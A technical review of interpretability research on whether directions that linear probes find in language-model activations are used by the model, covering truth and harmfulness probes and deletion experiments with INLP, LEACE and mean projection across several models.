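How well a truth probe transfers also depends on the type of task. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simpler factual statements. For counting, a probe trained on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country scored 0.82 on statements of the same kind, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can handle two cities by comparing them directly, without counting. If so, the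 two tasks would involve different sub-concepts of truth. The lists of five also make longer sentences, so a correlate of sentence length could contribute to the low score.

Prompt wording also changed the directions. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those trained without the question. A direction may therefore fail on a new dataset because the prompt differs, even if both datasets concern the same kind of truth.

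### Fifty-five kinds of harm

If the later directions carry sub-concepts, researchers can instead label the sub-concepts first and see how many directions they need. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful requests in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each category of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. Each category had ten prompts, and ten ordinary instructions served as the harmless examples.

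The probes' average accuracy was about 0.90. After each probe's direction was deleted, new probes still reached about 0.87. Shah and colleagues suggest that each category may therefore have a nonlinear representation, but the success of a second linear probe isn't evidence of nonlinearity. Remnants or copies would produce the same result.

They then stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and counted the singular directions needed to account for 95% of its total squared length. One direction was enough in all but one layer. The refitted probes were also similar to each other, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of the squared length in every layer. These results are poor evidence for 55 separate sub-concepts and suggest that both rounds of probes mostly found something common to all the categories.

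It is less clear whether the common direction represents harmfulness. The probes seem to have shared one set of harmless prompts, which makes their directions more similar even if the categories are unrelated. Suppose the average activations of the 55 categories and of the harmless set are equally long and mutually perpendicular. The 55 mean differences then share the harmless average, and a single direction accounts for 56/110, or 51%, of their total squared length. Reaching 95% would require a stronger common factor, but that factor may include style as well as harm, because the harmful questions and ordinary instructions came from different datasets.

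The probes' performance on other data gives some reason to suspect this. On harmful prompts and school mathematics problems from two new datasets, a classifier that combined all 55 probes had an average accuracy of only 0.65. Words with high scores included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The weight vectors also matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance when grouped. A more direct test would be to train a probe on one category with one set of harmless prompts, then test it on another category with harmless prompts from a different source.

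### Which tests separate the explanations

The clearest way to identify a correlate is to test the probe on data where the suspected correlation is reversed. Negated statements reverse the correlation between truth and city–country matching, and the near-zero AUROC in early layers is strong evidence that the probes there detect matching. But the researcher has to think of the correlate first. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) offers a broader check for anything a probe could have learned from wording. It trains a classifier on word sequences alone and tests it on the same new dataset as the activation probe. For probes trained on statements about cities and tested on negated Spanish translations, the wording classifier scored 0.50. Published probes for two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.96 and 0.99, so wording can't explain that transfer. The check doesn't cover correlates that word sequences miss, such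 as how familiar a fact is to the model.

Pairs of statements that differ only in truth also give some protection against correlated features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* shows that, in an idealised case, the difference between the two activations in each pair isolates the truth direction even if another feature correlates with truth across the dataset. Subtraction cancels whatever the pair has in common, such as its topic, but not a feature that changes whenever truth does, such as the word "not" if only the false statements contain it.

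Separating a sub-concept from a correlate requires new data of the same kind, collected differently. A direction for fictional truth should still work on statements that other writers produce about other stories, while one that depends on how a particular language model writes false statements should not. Ying and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of their true and false statements, and note that this may have introduced spurious features. Their cross-domain tests can't show whether the domain-specific directions carry kinds of truth or quirks of each dataset, because accuracy on the other domains would be at chance in either case.

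No transfer test reliably separates remnants from copies. Suppose an activation holds two noisy copies of the label, h = (y + ε₁, y + ε₂), where the noise terms are independent and normal with equal variance. Half the sum and the difference of the coordinates are

y + (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 and ε₁ − ε₂.

The two new noise terms are independent of each other, so only the first of these coordinates carries information about the label. The rewriting is linear and reversible, so it doesn't change what linear probes can predict on any dataset. The same activations can therefore be described as two copies or as one copy and an unrelated coordinate. New data can help tell these descriptions apart only if the copies have different sources and one copy fails on that data, as when a text gives a person's name but no pronoun. Otherwise the researcher has to look at how the network produces the two coordinates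 or how it uses them.

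## Which of the decodable directions the model uses

Probe results alone can't identify the directions a network uses, so researchers delete directions from the activations while the network is running, pass the edited activations to the later layers, and measure how the output changes. Any deletion can do some damage, so they also delete the same number of random directions for comparison.

### Deleting directions inside a running model

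Elazar and colleagues called this test amnesic probing. They deleted the INLP directions for a grammatical property from BERT's final activations and passed the result to the layer that predicts each word. As a second check, alongside the random control, they appended a code for the correct label to each edited activation and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property itself can explain the earlier drop.

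With the words visible to the model, BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Words correct after INLP | After random deletion | With labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
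| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the baseline of about 59%, yet deleting them slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a model can hold information it doesn't use at that point. When they hid the target words, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts and ends lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter a little when the model predicts a hidden word.

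In the table, damage always increases with the number of deleted directions, so it can't be used to rank the properties by importance. The random control only partly solves this problem. In a space of d dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/d of any vector's squared length. In BERT's 768 dimensions, 36 random directions therefore contain about 5% of whatever the model uses, and 738 contain about 96%. A small random deletion does almost nothing and a very large one destroys almost everything, so the comparison is most useful between these extremes. For coarse part of speech, for example, INLP did 32 points of damage and random deletion did 4.

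### When small deletions change nothing

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where it was known which properties should matter. The model decides whether a sentence follows from another that differs by one noun phrase. "Some animals bark" follows from "some dogs bark", but "no animals bark" doesn't follow from "no dogs bark". The correct answer depends on how the two noun phrases are related and on whether the context reverses the direction of the inference.

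In one experiment, INLP directions were deleted from the last layer of five BERT and RoBERTa models, just before the output head. One RoBERTa model had an accuracy of 79.8% before any deletion. Deleting the noun relation changed this by 0.06 points, deleting the context property changed it by 0.09, and deleting both raised it by 0.32. Even deleting the directions that predict the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points. Only one of the five models lost much accuracy from this last deletion (16.5 points).

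Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a model may use a property even if INLP leaves its output unchanged. When the property has only two or three classes, INLP deletes few of the model's dimensions, and the rest may hold the same information. A random deletion of the same size also leaves the output unchanged, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

The result for the correct answer suggests a further problem. The paper describes the output head as linear. If so, the head is a linear classifier that scores about 78% on the edited activations, while the refitted probe fell to about 41%. Either the probe missed information that was still linearly readable, or the head isn't linear (the standard RoBERTa head has a hidden layer). In both cases, the head could still get the answer from the edited activations, so the small loss is no evidence that the deleted information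 was unimportant.

They propose the opposite test, mnestic probing, which keeps only the INLP directions. If P is the projection INLP uses to remove those directions, the output head receives (I − P)h instead of Ph. This tests whether the model can work with those directions alone, whereas amnesic probing tests whether it can work without them.

Accuracy rose steeply as they restored the first directions for the correct answer, or for the two properties combined, and almost as steeply for the noun relation. For the context property, it rose hardly faster than with random directions. However, restoring three random directions sometimes matched the full model's accuracy and sometimes did far worse, so a single random draw can be misleading. Because the output must return to normal once enough directions are restored, the useful comparison is how quickly it does so with probe directions and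 with many random draws.

### The same test with fewer deletions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection and LEACE used one direction per class, so they again deleted at most K − 1 dimensions for K classes.

| Property | Method | Directions listed | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
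|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
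| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

After mean projection or LEACE, refitted probes were at most 3.5 points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. For fine-grained part of speech, mean projection lowered word-prediction accuracy by 29 points and INLP lowered it by 80. So up to 51 of INLP's 80 points may come from deleting more than was needed to prevent linear decoding. Some of those 51 points could still reflect the loss of part-of-speech information, because BERT's standard word-prediction head is nonlinear and might use information that linear probes can't detect.

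The label check supports the first explanation. With the correct labels returned, accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection but only to 92.2% after INLP. For grammatical relations, it recovered to 96.8% and 87.1%. Mean projection and LEACE also affected the output more selectively than INLP. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech, correct predictions of words such as "the" and "a" fell from 88% to 21% with either method, while predictions of verbs were unaffected. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 such words, so they are rough.

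For two of the three properties, random deletion did more damage than INLP, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this to mean that INLP failed the control. But the control wasn't fair in those cases, because it matched the number of classifier weight vectors when it should have matched the number of dimensions deleted. Since 779 random vectors span all 768 dimensions, deleting them left nothing, and accuracy fell to 4.67%, the same as when Elazar and colleagues deleted everything. INLP's vectors overlap much more. In the version with hidden words, deleting 900 INLP directions lowered the rank of the activations by only 440, while deleting 900 random ones would have left nothing. For coarse part of speech, 240 INLP directions lowered the rank by 210, so the control was nearly fair, and INLP did much more damage than random deletion.

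The count of directions is also unstable. With the same model and data, INLP found 585 directions for fine-grained part of speech in the original study and 765 in the re-run. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random starting weights. They report single runs, though they saw similar results when they repeated some of them.

### Deleting one direction or a hundred

Jiang deleted directions inside the model and refitted a probe, to compare each change in output with the information still available. The experiments used small networks, with four layers of width 128, in five designs: the transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang trained each design four times on each of three tasks: parity (odd or even), bracket depth, and permutations. In the permutation task, the network tracks the combined result of a series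 of reorderings of three objects, which has six possible values.

Jiang edited the first layer where a probe came close to its best score, and measured damage as

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

A score of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the network has fallen to chance.

Deleting only the probe's direction hardly ever lowered the refitted probe's accuracy, and it reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy on parity and permutations by between 0 and 4.9%. (An appendix doesn't match the main text on parity, giving larger losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.) A researcher who saw the small losses and didn't refit the probe might conclude that the networks don't use the information. On bracket depth, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the same deletion, but the refitted probe was again as accurate as before. Neither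 result tests whether the network needs the information, because the deletion didn't remove it.

Jiang then ran INLP, with a limit of 100 directions, and deleted the whole set.

| Task (chance) | Network | Directions | Refitted probe after | Damage | Damage from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (0.50) | Transformer | 96, some at limit | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
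| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100, at limit | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100, at limit | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Permutations (0.17) | Transformer | 96, some at limit | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 97, some at limit | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 100, at limit | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
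| Permutations | GRU | 100, at limit | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |
| Bracket depth (0.09) | Transformer | 100, at limit | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 100, at limit | 0.446 | 0.699 | 0.307 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba-2 | 100, at limit | 0.402 | 0.850 | 0.354 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 100, at limit | 0.422 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| Bracket depth | GRU | 100, at limit | 0.381 | 0.904 | 0.641 |

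In nine of the ten parity and permutation rows, the damage was between 0.78 and 0.98, while random deletions did at most 0.039. Deleting only a single direction would lead to the opposite conclusion.

In 12 of the 15 rows, at least some runs reached the limit before the probe fell to chance, so erasure was incomplete in those runs. In the LSTM on parity, a new probe still predicted parity with 86% accuracy after 100 of the 128 dimensions were removed, even though the network had lost nearly all its ability to do the task.

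The position of the edit probably explains this. For parity and permutations, Jiang mostly edited the last layer, after which normally only normalisation and the output head remain. The head's weights are fixed, so it behaves like a frozen probe, which can fail where a refitted probe succeeds. The last layer also has to carry the answer in some form, so it would be surprising if a network still worked after everything linearly related to the answer was deleted. The firmest conclusion from the parity and permutation results is that the near-zero losses from single deletions were misleading.

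The Mamba network mentioned earlier kept its accuracy on parity after 23 deletions, which Jiang reports as the only case in the grid where an apparently complete erasure had no effect. But the edit was at the last layer. If the output head is linear, its weights should work as a probe on the edited activations, apart from the effect of normalisation, so a refitted probe should score above chance. The refitted probe may have missed information the head was using. Applying the head's weights to the edited activations as a probe would show whether it did.

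The bracket networks are a better test of use because Jiang edited earlier layers, which leaves more computation after the edit. But deleting 100 random directions also did a lot of damage in these networks. A yes-or-no answer can survive a deletion that shrinks every score, but telling eleven depths apart probably requires more precise values. Jiang therefore compared the networks after 32 deletions. The damage was 0.83 for the transformer, 0.56 for Mamba and 0.67 for Mamba-2, while random deletions did less than 0.04. For the LSTM and GRU, the damage was 0.57 and 0.73, but random deletions did 0.28 and 0.14, so the evidence for these two is weaker.

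Jiang fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity and bracket depth, then deleted up to 256 directions from their 768-dimensional representations. Linear decodability fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. On parity, Pythia still lost 0.71 of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba lost 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random deletions. On bracket depth, Pythia lost 0.92, but it lost 0.42 from random deletions alone. Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds on the loss that complete erasure would cause.

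Deleting a single direction can also give misleading results if the activations hardly vary along it. Jiang trained the probes on standardized coordinates and converted their weights back by dividing by each coordinate's standard deviation, which gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In Mamba-130M on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%. To separate the effect of a direction from the effect of its variance, Jiang also deleted random directions with about the same variance as the probe's. This reduced performance by at most 0.004 in any of 32 settings.

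The layer with the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the one where deleting the probe's direction has the largest effect. On bracket depth, probes for Mamba-130M were most accurate at layer 23, where deleting the direction reduced performance by 0.7%, compared with 46% at layer 19. For Pythia-160M, probes were most accurate at layer 11, but deletion had the largest effect at layer 7.

### When output and decodability separate

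In the informal GPT-2 experiment, deleting the direction of a very accurate gender classifier made little difference to the generated text. The experimenter had to delete more than five dimensions chosen this way to affect the model's use of gender. Deleting the single R-LACE direction changed the text much more, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was appropriate. After a prompt about someone called Ezra, the unedited model used "he" in all three completions. The model used "he" in two of three completions after the R-LACE deletion, and in none when the experimenter instead reversed each activation's position along that direction.

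Three completions are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and some of it may come from general damage to the model. In GPT-Neo-125M, the R-LACE direction had extremely large values, and deleting it harmed the model's text on every topic. A random direction with the same variance would have been a useful control. Still, the reversal changed the pronouns in the expected way, which general damage doesn't easily explain.

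A model's output can also change while a concept remains almost perfectly decodable. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that after up to 100 directions associated with a text's language were removed, refitted probes could still tell eleven languages apart with at least 99.7% accuracy in every test. Those tests edited stored activations at one layer and didn't run the rest of the model. In a separate experiment, the researchers reduced the language component in Qwen2.5-7B's middle layers and enlarged it in the later ones while the model answered mathematics problems.

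| Edit | Correct answers | Answers in the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| 10 directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| 1 direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

Even at "full strength", an edit changes the language component by only 30%, so no edit deletes it and each could in principle be undone. Yet with ten directions edited, the model switched language in about a fifth of its answers, so these directions can affect the output even though a probe doesn't need them to identify the language. It is less clear whether the effect is specific to language, because none of the 37 edits used a random subspace. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English ones raised accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered the share of answers in the right language by 65 points. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from moving the model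 towards English rather than from better reasoning. The small joint gain from one direction also needs confirmation, because the researchers chose that edit on the same problems they used to evaluate it.

A later layer can make a concept readable again after an edit has made it unreadable to every linear probe. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies AION-1, which estimates a galaxy's redshift (how far its light has shifted towards longer wavelengths) from an image and brightness measurements. The paper first shows that the model uses a galaxy's apparent size. Replacing the galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered R² for redshift from 0.931 to 0.556.

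They then used LEACE to delete one direction for size from the output of the first of twelve blocks. The R² of a refitted probe fell from 0.903 to 0 there, but rose to 0.909 after the attention step of the next block, almost the same as in the unedited model.

This is consistent with the theorem about equal averages, which covers only linear predictors at the edited layer. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on activations averaged over all parts of the input, but attention is nonlinear and can combine those parts in other ways. The earlier label for whether two variables have the same sign is a simpler example. No linear probe can read the label from the two variables, but one can after a later layer multiplies them.

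Deleting the size information lowered the R² of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control deletion fitted to shuffled labels. The size information that reappeared therefore didn't fully replace what the edit had removed. Even if R² hadn't fallen, the model could still have used size, because the later blocks could have worked with the recovered information. Ruling this out requires deleting the concept again at each later layer, as the LEACE study did for part of speech in LLaMA.

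Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to which of AION-1's attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention step, mattered for its redshift estimates. Probes predicted size better from one head in the first block than from any other, with an R² of 0.767, but switching that head off changed the R² of the redshift estimate by less than 0.002. Probes on the other eleven heads together predicted size just as well. When Zhang and colleagues switched off another head, from which probes could read little about size or dust, the redshift R² fell by 0.052, far more than for any other head in the block.

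There is strong evidence that models use a decodable direction to choose between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee had found that deleting this one direction made new probes fail. To test whether the models use it, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial tokens with embeddings statistically similar to real ones, and varied only each token's position along the direction. They put the tokens in a Chinese sentence and asked for an English translation. In all three models, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an" as the token moved from the average position of words that start with a consonant sound to that of words that start with a vowel sound. The models had never seen these tokens, so they couldn't have memorised which article to use. However, varying one direction can't show whether the models use others too.

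### Why the count and the damage don't give the number of used directions

Jiang's parity networks allow a rare comparison between the erasure count and the number of directions used, which is nearly known in advance. If the output head is linear, a network with two possible answers chooses between them by the difference between two scores, which, apart from normalisation, depends on the last layer's activation along only one direction. With six possible permutations, at most five directions matter. INLP deleted an average of 66 to 100 directions for parity and 77 to 100 for permutations, mostly at the last layer. Almost all of them were therefore not needed to describe what the output head uses, even though deleting the whole set did great damage.

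The damage doesn't show how many directions the model uses either. Take the earlier activation X = (S + N, N), where the label is the sign of S, and suppose two networks each use one direction. Network A outputs the sign of X·(1, −1) = S, and network B outputs the sign of X·(1, 0) = S + N.

| Directions deleted | Refitted probe | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |
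| (1, −1) | 64.8% | 50% | 64.8% |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two networks use different directions, but INLP takes two rounds and the damage is complete at the end in both. Neither the number of rounds nor the final damage shows which direction a network uses, or that it uses only one.

Plotting the model's output after each deletion distinguishes Network A from Network B. Network A fails after the first deletion, even though a refitted probe can still find the concept. Network B loses 41% of its above-chance accuracy at the first deletion and the rest at the second. Plotting the refitted probe's accuracy alongside the output shows whether the model fails before the information is gone, and a curve for random deletions shows how much of the loss to expect from shrinking the space. Jiang's bracket results needed all three curves, because random deletions did too much damage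 at 100 deletions for a clear comparison, but little damage at 32 for three of the five designs.

The number of steps in such a curve depends on the order of deletion, so it still doesn't measure how many directions the model uses. Deleting the mean-difference direction (1, 0) first leaves (0, N), and both networks immediately fall to chance. Similarly, the permutation transformer lost at most 4.9% of its above-chance accuracy after one deletion, 49% after 32 and 97% after about 96, although its output head could use no more than five directions.

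Keeping only some directions gives a more useful limit. If a network produces the same outputs when only k directions remain at a layer, it needs at most k directions for that behaviour on those inputs. The test has to compare the outputs themselves, because they can change without accuracy falling. In the toy example, keeping only (1, −1) leaves (S/2, −S/2). This removes the noise that network B normally uses and raises its accuracy from 75% to 100%, but its answers then match its original ones only 75% of the time.
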